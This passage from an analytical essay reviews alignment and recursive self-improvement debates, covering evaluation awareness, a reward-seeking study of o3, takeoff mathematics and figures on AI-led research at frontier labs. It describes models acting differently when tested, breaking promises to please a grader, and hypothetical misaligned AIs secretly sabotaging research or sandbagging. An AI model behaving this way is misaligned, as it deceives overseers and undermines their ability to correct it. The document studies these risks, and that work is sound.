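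Byrnes answers that passing on ideas is only part of how knowledge grows. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones they keep. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. An AI that could do the same in any field would discover options that its training never covered, as humans did with contraception. Even so, Byrnes doesn't think evolution is a great analogy for AI training. He also discusses Beren Millidge's opposite thesis, that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes an AI will have, and ends up mostly pessimistic. On that reading, a boxed system doing research faster than its staff can follow would be closer to the conditions Soares worries about than a chatbot is.

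Good behaviour today counts for very little against either argument, which is a weakness of both. Soares acknowledges this "inconvenient property" of his model and expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late. The treacherous turn is easier to test, because a system would have to tell tests from real use before it could exploit the difference, and its first attempts at deception would probably be clumsy. Bensinger and colleagues predict this clumsy stage and complain that observers take the clumsiness to mean the behaviour is harmless.

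### Models that recognise tests

Leading models can already distinguish an evaluation from real use, according to several studies cited in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for this distinction in the internal activity of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found that the distinction grew stronger with model size, following a power law.

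A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos's internal activity showed it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. Test awareness was already the evaluation group METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR answered "Uncertain" when asked whether it agreed that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals.

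Researchers can also use steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one internal signal of this recognition made a model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more, though still at a lower rate than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says such results are to be expected if models behave better because they notice the test, though questions about cause remain.

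The effect may not always run in that direction. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". Steering also gives testers a partial remedy. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code during evaluations, then steered it to write code in a test as it would in ordinary use. That is encouraging, but a habit of annotating code is much simpler than a plan to deceive.

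These findings show that a model can treat a test differently from real use, which is one step of the treacherous turn and already makes tests less informative. They provide almost no evidence for another step, that the model has a lasting aim it is protecting. A model might behave well in tests simply because training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

### What a model learns from its grader

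*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates that simpler possibility. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developer wants, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the two kinds of model behave identically.

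To separate them, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a model might disbelieve information given in a prompt or treat it as a test. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote code in the style it had learned the grader liked, the model was following the grader over the leadership.

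They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it worked less well for a model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, using versions with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training. Preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

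The most telling experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then was given a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, the figure was 9%. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the training run. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

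In the experiment, the model's apparent honesty depends on what it expects a grader to reward. If there is no grader, or the model can fool the grader, it no longer has that reason to act honestly. Højmark and colleagues also explain why more training may not help. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants already gets full marks, so training does not push it to change.

This falls short of a treacherous turn. A model can seek a good mark from its grader without having any plan for when it becomes powerful, and the method cannot show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. The evidence of a rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably.

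As o3 became more capable, its good behaviour depended more on the grader, which is roughly the kind of decay Soares predicted in the sharp left turn. But the change built up over the run, in a model far too weak to be dangerous, and researchers found a way to measure it. That is some evidence for the critics who expect at least part of the problem to appear early.

### Who is working on the harder problem?

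A company that sells a coding assistant loses customers if the assistant deletes tests and reports success, so it has a commercial reason to fix that behaviour whatever it thinks about superintelligence. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 essay, argues that this incentive leaves the harder problem of aligning superintelligence neglected. Product work suits the machine-learning skills that companies already hire for, and its experiments give quick answers. The results make money immediately, and outside funders can judge them more easily than theory. The essay estimates that somewhere in the middle tens of people worldwide focus on what its author considers the main open questions about superintelligence.

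An earlier essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, made a similar complaint about training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers. The method works fairly well while people can tell good answers from bad ones, but it will probably fail when they no longer can. In 2022, Soares reviewed various research proposals to explain why he thought the sharp left turn remained neglected. Conitzer, who is more charitable, imagines humans whose task is to serve ants, as a superintelligence might serve us. Many alignment methods look hopeless for that case, but he suggests that their inventors may have had a less extreme kind of AI in mind.

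The neglect argument assumes that the two problems differ. The 2026 essay sets a demanding standard for superintelligence alignment that a system fails if someone could use it to build a successor that breaks its safeguards. In the comments, one reader objected with the example of an aligned model confined to an isolated computer, whose users ask it to write an attack on another model so they can learn to defend against it. It isn't obvious that the model should refuse. Another objected that society could prevent dangerous AI research through surveillance, as it does with nuclear weapons, instead of relying on every model to prevent it.

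The author cares so much about successors because a small risk at each step can add up. Suppose each AI system designs the next, and every step carries a 1% risk that the safeguards fail for good. After fifty steps, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Another objection in the comments was that each model might hold its principles more firmly than the one before. If the first step carried a 1% risk and each later step carried half the risk of the one before it, the total would stay below 2% over any number of steps. A commenter proposed terms that fit these two cases. "Local" alignment holds within a known range of conditions, while "asymptotic" alignment becomes more certain as the system does more work. Nobody has shown which kind a product like Claude has.

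Commercial incentives may also cover more of the problem than the essay acknowledges. As companies sell agents that work for days on problems their customers don't understand, they will need ways to check work that people cannot check themselves, and this problem is most severe with a superintelligence. On the other hand, customers pay for results that look right, and a company gains little from removing a flaw that would appear only in a system able to escape correction. The argument that the problem is neglected is strongest for such flaws. Even then, a small field is worth joining only if a newcomer can make progress in it, and according to the essay it is hard to tell who is making any.

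### Starting before the systems exist

If a method will take twenty years to find and the system that needs it may arrive in five, researchers should start looking for it before the system exists. MIRI made this case in its early research agenda, arguing that foundational work could begin immediately and would make aligned systems easier to develop later. Much of the agenda concerned how to design an agent that would reliably pursue a set of objectives, even in situations its programmers had never imagined.

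Simple ideas can take a long time to find. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is the function that determines how strongly an artificial neuron responds. For decades researchers mostly used a complicated and fragile function. The replacement, which works much better, just outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The delay only slowed progress in machine learning. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* argues that theory has to come before some experiments with a superintelligence, because if the theory is wrong, the people running the experiment may not survive to see the result.

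AI itself may shorten the time needed to solve alignment. Suppose a problem needs ten years of human work in which each step depends on the last, and AI makes that work ten times faster. A six-month takeoff would then allow the equivalent of five years' work, so people must have done the other five beforehand. With a hundredfold speed-up, the whole problem would take about five weeks. Kraus regards such help as perhaps the best reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem alone would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. John Wentworth similarly worries that AI will produce flawed research and nobody will catch the flaws.

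A head start also helps little if the theory concerns the wrong kind of system. The agents in MIRI's early agenda had explicit objectives that a programmer could write down, whereas a language model gets its behaviour from training on text. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that existing models show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. They mention Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, which threatened users for reasons nobody has fully explained. They use this to argue against building anything stronger, but it also implies that much of the slow work consists of studying weak systems, so the case for starting early does not by itself favour pure theory.

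### Would a solution for the hardest case cover the rest?

Engineers sometimes design for the heaviest load because a structure that can carry it can also carry lighter ones, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a bridge built for fifteen-ton trucks. A method that kept a superintelligence honest even when it could easily fool its developers should also work on a system that fools them only occasionally. AI also develops unevenly, so a system may be far beyond people in a few fields long before it is a superintelligence. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives this as one reason to study the extreme case early.

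The comparison fails when weaker systems fail for different reasons than stronger ones. A lighter truck puts the same kind of stress on a bridge as a heavier one, only less of it. But a weak AI may invent a legal citation because it does not know the law, and better goals would not give it that knowledge. Some proposals for superintelligence would also make little sense for a weaker system. For example, instead of writing down what is good, developers might tell an AI to work out what humanity would want after long reflection. Soares thinks even the first AGI should have a simpler task than that.

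A method that makes superintelligence safe might also go largely unused on weaker systems, even if it would work on them in principle. If it doubled the time needed to train each system, a company might accept the delay for a machine that could otherwise kill everyone but refuse it for a customer-service agent. Carlsmith warns against assuming that one technique must work at every level of capability. He would rather have the first safe superintelligence help align the next. If it reported that it could not help, people would at least know to stop.

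### The benefits, and the option of not building it

The reasons so far have all concerned danger, but people also want the benefits of superintelligence, and Carlsmith includes both in his definition of the alignment problem. To solve it, developers must build superintelligent agents while avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seize power that nobody intended them to have and leave humans sidelined or dead. Developers must also gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases, and be able to draw safely on the agents' main useful abilities. They don't have to use that access, so the problem would still be solved if people could use the system to cure cancer but chose not to.

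This definition helps explain the focus on superintelligence. A developer who wanted only safety could switch everything off. Getting the benefits safely is harder, because the abilities that would make a superintelligence useful would also make it dangerous if it turned against people. The benefit Carlsmith cares about most is help with the arrival of advanced AI itself, including designing safer successors and making better decisions about what to do next. He also sees a case for seeking that help from systems less capable than a superintelligence.

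Carlsmith's standard for a solution is lower than many people expect. A solution need not work for every more powerful system that follows, keep the world safe forever, or give the AI a perfect copy of human values. Soares does not ask for perfection either, and is willing to call an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Carlsmith distinguishes two other ways to escape disaster. People handle the problem if they build superintelligent agents safely but cannot use most of their abilities. For instance, they might keep a superintelligence confined to a very restrictive environment and use it only for mathematics. People avoid the problem if they never build such agents, as is the case today. They might still get some of the benefits of superintelligence from AI without goals of its own, agents only a little better than people, or humans with enhanced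 minds, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour avoidance. They want an international treaty to halt any research that could lead to superintelligence, because they do not think anyone can solve the problem with present knowledge. So researchers can treat superintelligence as the case alignment must solve and still hope that nobody will have to solve it soon. Carlsmith also considers avoidance an option, but works on a solution because companies may build superintelligent agents quite soon, whether or not that is wise.

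## What must be true of the self-improvement loop?

How soon a company could build a superintelligent agent depends partly on how much AI can speed up the work. In the boxed scenario, AI has to speed it up enormously with the hardware already in the developer's data centre.

### Only one loop fits in the box

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software feedback loop, AI finds better training methods, better data or better ways of using a finished model, and the resulting AI is a better researcher. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots produce more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

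A boxed system can run only the software loop. It could design a chip, but an outside factory would have to make it, and making enough chips to matter would take many months. Building a new factory takes years. Training a new model takes about three months and needs nobody outside the company. The software loop will probably also be the first that AI can run alone, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. By contrast, much of the knowledge behind chipmaking passes from master to apprentice at firms that don't build AI.

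Davidson and colleagues think the software loop is the least likely to keep accelerating, which counts against the scenario. They put the chance at about 50%, compared with 65% for chip technology, 80% for chip production and 90% for all three loops together. They call these numbers very rough, and they set aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

One very uncertain estimate is that the software loop could make software about a trillion times more efficient before reaching physical limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it) has produced one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, a trillionfold increase would produce four such jumps. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to turn a human-level researcher into a superintelligence.

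Davidson and colleagues describe three futures they find fairly plausible. The boxed scenario needs the rapid one, in which software alone improves at least a millionfold within months. In the gradual future, progress accelerates only once robots are building chip factories. In the bumpy future, software improves rapidly but slows after a gain of about a thousandfold, or one GPT-sized jump, and significantly superhuman AI comes only after a long industrial expansion. A company could hardly keep either of these two futures inside a data centre.

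### The standard model

Most recent attempts to work out what the software loop would do start from an equation that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to study how research raises productivity. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers progress about 29% more slowly each time the software doubles in efficiency.

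While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting A for R makes the right-hand side a constant times A^(λ−β), so doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Since the time to double is inversely proportional to the growth rate, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

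So the loop speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

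Forethought illustrates returns above 1 with the growth of the human population. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and each later doubling was faster, taking 660 years, then 140, 60 and finally 40, which brought it to 6.4 billion in 2000. But the next doubling will take longer, if it happens at all, because people now have fewer children. The earlier doubling times alone would have given no reason to expect this slowdown.

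Some invented numbers show how much depends on r. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months.

| λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Time to a trillionfold gain (40 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 9.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | the same length | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 11% longer | 4.2 years | 144 years |

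When λ is 1, the doublings take 3 months, then 2.1, then 1.5, and so on. Their total never exceeds 3 / (1 − 2^(−0.5)), or about ten months, however many there are. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date (a vertical asymptote, or singularity). When λ is 0.5, software improves sixteenfold every year for as long as the equation holds. When λ is 0.35, progress gradually slows.

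### Why the ten-month explosion would not happen

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the λ = 1 case, the tenth doubling would take four days and the twentieth about three hours, while training a leading model takes about three months. Developers can make some improvements much faster, for instance by fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools. But Davidson and colleagues report an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a selection of these enhancements was worth only a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute, or two to five doublings. They therefore think a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom considered in 2014, is now very unlikely.

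A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help produce the next one, and Ord builds this delay into the mathematics. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. That approximation works well for a microphone placed 30 metres from its own loudspeaker, which also feeds back in steps, because each step lasts only about a tenth of a second, but the steps in AI development can last months.

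A curve becomes steeper if each step rises further or takes less time. Ord proves that only shorter steps can produce a vertical asymptote. If every generation takes at least, say, a week, the company can complete only finitely many generations before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the gains become. For an asymptote, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The gains only need to add up without limit, and each can be smaller than the last.

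Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that satisfies both conditions. Suppose AIs that do research run on computers, and they take two years to double the computers' speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. Real factories could not produce new computers that quickly, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that any important generation time can approach zero.

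The delay changes the λ = 1 case a great deal. Suppose the developer must complete a three-month generation before any of its improvements count, and the first generation doubles the software's efficiency. With the same returns, the next three generations multiply efficiency by about 2.4, 3.2 and 4.9. After a year the software is 76 times as efficient, whereas in the continuous equation its efficiency passed every finite level early in the eleventh month. After eighteen months it is about 21,000 times as efficient. The delay removes the asymptote and gives the developer's staff a few more months, but the growth is still an explosion by any ordinary standard.

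Ord instead expects growth to speed up at first, as AI shortens the time each generation takes. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady exponential rate. Progress would finally level off as the systems approached some ceiling, which could be far below perfect intelligence. The loop might stop at the best that neural networks can do, run out of data on some subjects, or stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

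Ord also points out that A in these equations measures efficiency, so they describe an explosion of cheap research labour in which no single researcher becomes more intelligent. He treats this as a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he notes that with present methods, even unlimited computing power might not be enough to do that in fields where no program can check the quality of an answer. The boxed scenario requires the loop to turn efficiency into ability in virtually all domains, and nobody yet has a good mathematical model of that conversion.

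### A large speed-up without an explosion

Self-improvement could speed up software progress at first even if returns are below 1. Sceptics often argue that returns will be that low and conclude that self-improvement will fizzle, which doesn't quite follow. With the invented numbers above, software improves about 11-fold in the first year if r is 0.7 and 16-fold if r is 1. Davidson and colleagues put the recent rate at about threefold a year, so even the slowing loop, with r at 0.7, makes a little over two years of ordinary software progress in its first year.

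A 2026 technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, reached a higher figure. According to Marlow's *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, the note set r to 0.7, kept its median estimates for the other parameters, and still got 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, without any new hardware. Much of the gain comes when a company replaces a few hundred human researchers with a vast number of faster AI ones. Progress jumps at that point whatever the value of r, which mainly determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

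The 3.5-year figure depends on a sudden switch from human to automated research. In practice, slightly weaker systems would already have sped up the work for months and found many of the easier improvements. Allowing for this lowers the figure to about 2.5 years.

The feedback helps even when it is too weak to sustain itself. If r is 0.5, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The total is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement, so at r = 0.9 it is ten times as large. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson uses this formula and credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the underlying point. Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress would be 3.3 times faster after automation and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times faster, assuming that the supply of computing power keeps growing at a constant rate. This is lower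 than the Alignment Forum figure partly because the calculator has no term for the initial jump.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also gets large effects from deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, AI becomes a thousand to ten million times more efficient by 2035, without fully automated coding or superhuman judgment about which research to pursue. That model, too, relies on computing power continuing to grow.

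These results make rapid progress more likely than you would expect from a debate about explosions, but they support the boxed scenario only if superintelligence is close to AGI. A loop with r = 0.7 might cover three years of ordinary progress in about a year, but it slows down before it covers fifteen. In the invented example, the tenth doubling takes nearly eight months, about the recent human-led pace. After that, the company has to wait for new chips, as other companies do.

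### Are the returns high enough?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how much effort went into an area of AI with how much more efficient the software became. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas range from 0.8 to 3.5. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted for various factors, including kinds of progress other than efficiency, and estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That year, Davidson and Daniel Eth also considered the case in which AI keeps shortening its own training time. As Ord says, they didn't suggest that this could go on indefinitely.

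A value of 1.2 is above the threshold, but too close to it to produce anything like the ten-month explosion. With β still at 0.5, each doubling would take about 7% less time than the last, and a thousandfold gain would take 22 months. At 0.4, the bottom of the range, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last. The evidence is therefore compatible with both a loop that explodes and one that quickly runs down. Ord adds that a value measured over a limited period isn't conclusive, since returns may change later, and that the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold. An estimate above 1 is some evidence for acceleration but doesn't establish that it will happen.

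The estimates also come from years when AI companies were buying hardware as well as hiring people. Some of the progress came from the extra experiments that hardware made possible, and a boxed system cannot get more chips to run them. Suppose that doubling both the researchers and the experiments produces 1.4 doublings of software efficiency, and that half of this gain is due to the researchers. Doubling the researchers alone then produces only 0.7 doublings, so progress slows down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 is meant to count only the researchers' contribution, so it already adjusts for this, but the adjustment depends on how much of the past progress one attributes to researchers rather than experiments.

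A training trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and an AI company can afford only a few large runs. A hundred thousand automated researchers would produce far more ideas than the company could test at full scale. They would have to get better at choosing which ideas to test, a skill researchers seem to learn largely from the results of earlier experiments. Better software eases the shortage of computing power somewhat, because an algorithm that trains the same model with half the computing power allows twice as many experiments on models of that quality. But it doesn't help much with questions that require the largest runs.

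*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* offers a thought experiment on the other side, about an AI company with the same total computing power as a real one but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. The essay argues that they should then expect a company with many more researchers, all thinking much faster, to make correspondingly more. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that labour hardly matters, but it assumes that the returns to labour continue as labour increases. A restaurant kitchen that went from ten cooks to one would serve far fewer meals, but it might not serve many more if it went to a hundred cooks with the same ovens.

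The equation also assumes that AI does all of the research. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the remaining 5%, research would go only 20 times faster. At 99%, the limit would be 100 times. A 20-fold speedup could still be dangerous, but the loop couldn't accelerate past it until AI took over more of the work, and the last few per cent may include the tasks that are hardest to hand over, such as deciding which line of research to abandon.

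Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, note that leading companies increasingly use AI in their research and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. METR, for instance, has estimated that AI assistance accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that coding assistants are making hard engineering problems approachable and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but he does not think this leads to a fast takeoff. Heavy use of AI shows that AI has begun to contribute to its own improvement, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that process could continue without people.

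### Many small contributions

Robin Hanson has long objected that one team would find it very hard to outgrow the rest of the world. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that innovation consists mostly of small contributions by many people in many organisations, who copy and build on one another's work. He thinks this is also true of general intelligence, because a capable mind relies on a large stock of useful knowledge and skills, not on a single insight that one project could find and keep to itself.

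This was a strong argument against the program in the basement. It is weaker against a modern laboratory, where a data centre full of automated researchers could make thousands of small contributions. If progress comes from tuning many details, such a large and tireless workforce might even be ideal. But Hanson's point about organisations still applies. A leading AI company currently benefits from open research, its rivals' products, its suppliers' engineers and its customers' complaints. If it pulled far ahead, it would have less and less to learn from its rivals, and its own systems would have to make up for that loss as well as do the work of its staff. The more past progress depended on outsiders, the more the usual estimates of r overstate what one company could do alone.

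Yudkowsky made the case for high returns in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central question is how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference within several million years. Yudkowsky argued that if improvements to the brain had met steeply diminishing returns, each further gain should have taken far longer than the last, and that the evolutionary record shows no sign of such a slowdown.

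He also responded to the point that science now needs many more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. He argued that society has only added brains of the same design, which have to communicate through talk and papers, and has never been able to add better ones. In terms of the standard model, adding human researchers shows how well parallel effort adds up, which may be a poor guide to what happens when every researcher becomes more able at once.

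That answer identifies a real gap in the estimates, which are mostly based on the number of researchers, with little on the effect of making them cleverer. The evolutionary evidence is harder to use because it covers the stretch from ape to human, while the scenario depends on the stretch above human, where returns could be better or worse. Natural selection was also not a research process, and it didn't face the chip shortages that could slow AI development. If people owe much of their success to passing on ideas, as Quintin Pope emphasises, then better brains explain less of it, and Yudkowsky's estimate of what better brains achieve should be lower.

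### Would a misaligned system build its successor?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that the systems doing the research try to make it succeed. Peter Salib, a law professor, questions this assumption for the systems that alignment researchers worry about. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that the usual reason for fearing AI applies to an AI as well. People have reason to fear a more capable system with different goals, because it would compete with them for resources and might get rid of them. A misaligned AI with goals of its own has the same reason not to create one. Salib uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

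Salib uses an imaginary AI that makes paperclips to show why it is difficult for an AI to give its successor the same goals. Its developers reward it for every paperclip, but during training it earns the reward by bending metal, and bending metal becomes its goal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient, and casting becomes its goal. The developers get more paperclips, but the original system now has to compete with a more capable one for metal.

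Researchers have seen a simple version of this in an AI they trained to open chests in a virtual world. The world had more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that had picked up a goal in this way would face much the same alignment problem as its developers when it built a successor. The goal would be spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read, so the AI could not easily copy it into the successor.

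Salib argues that an AI would probably recognise this danger before it could do anything about it. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best existing systems, and nobody has solved alignment. If the gaps in difficulty between these tasks are similar for AI, a system of roughly human ability would see the risk and be able to build a successor, but not to align it. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

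AI systems in a laboratory may not have much choice about whether to help build their successors. The developer decides what its systems work on, and companies already use each model to help build the next. A system that refused would reveal that it had goals to protect, and the developer could retrain it or use another model. Salib recognises that people could push ahead anyway, and suggests that AIs might secretly hold them back by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing misleading results. But a system able to do that undetected would already be a serious problem for its developer. It might also use its position to influence later systems instead of delaying them. Ord lists among the dangers of self-improvement that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one.

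Salib's argument also has less force against improvements that leave the system's goals alone. If an AI rewrites the code that runs it so that the same model needs half the computing power, it gains capacity without training a rival. Salib replies that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities, and that copies of a system might compete if each valued only its own results. Those risks seem smaller than that of training a new model from scratch. A cautious misaligned system could therefore work hard on efficiency while doing poor work on everything else. Its developer would see the loop slowing down and might reasonably conclude that good ideas were running out.

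## What does the evidence say about that loop so far?

Nobody has yet run the software feedback loop without people in it, so nobody has seen whether it speeds up or slows down. The evidence so far covers only parts of the loop. AI companies have measured how much of their own research AI does, and outside groups have tried to find out whether this has sped up progress and where AI fails when it does a whole research project alone.

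### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which reported that Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August. A GovAI paper by Chan and others describes this as work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, and compares it with 1% five months earlier.

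IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated the 26% figure. The company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI divided each kind of work, and a separate Claude grader rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, a person gives a high-level instruction and only supervises while the AI does most of the task. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none of it reached AL5.

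The 26% therefore measures AI's share of the work and is weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. If AI did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times faster. The true speedup should be larger because AI also helps with most of the rest, but it could be smaller if the tasks AI leads matter least to the next model.

Much of the supervision is automated too. In August, one monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents could act on them and blocked about 0.002%. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes about 50 of them to people.

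OpenAI has instead measured how often its agents complete research tasks. Chan and others cite a September 2026 report in which OpenAI said its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. OpenAI gave more detail in a November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI concluded that humans were "still central to AI development".

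OpenAI's 46% is a success rate and Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work, so the higher number doesn't mean OpenAI has automated more. The two OpenAI reports are also compatible, because an agent can often finish a long job of a familiar kind and still fail at a three-hour job that requires understanding intricate software.

### How much more researchers produce

A second kind of evidence compares researchers' output with and without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

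In a July 2026 note published by METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) gives the gain in total output as the gain in code raised to the power of that share, which is 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold. Every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than twofold. But he assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If AI writes wordier code and the true gain in code is threefold, the same formula gives only a 1.7-fold gain in output.

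Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 respondents was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's survey of AI use that May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work.

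An example from Anthropic illustrates the difference between speed and value. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists this among the work that would not have happened without Claude, so the company gained fixes it had not considered worth four years of an engineer's time, rather than saving those four years.

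People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Has progress become faster?

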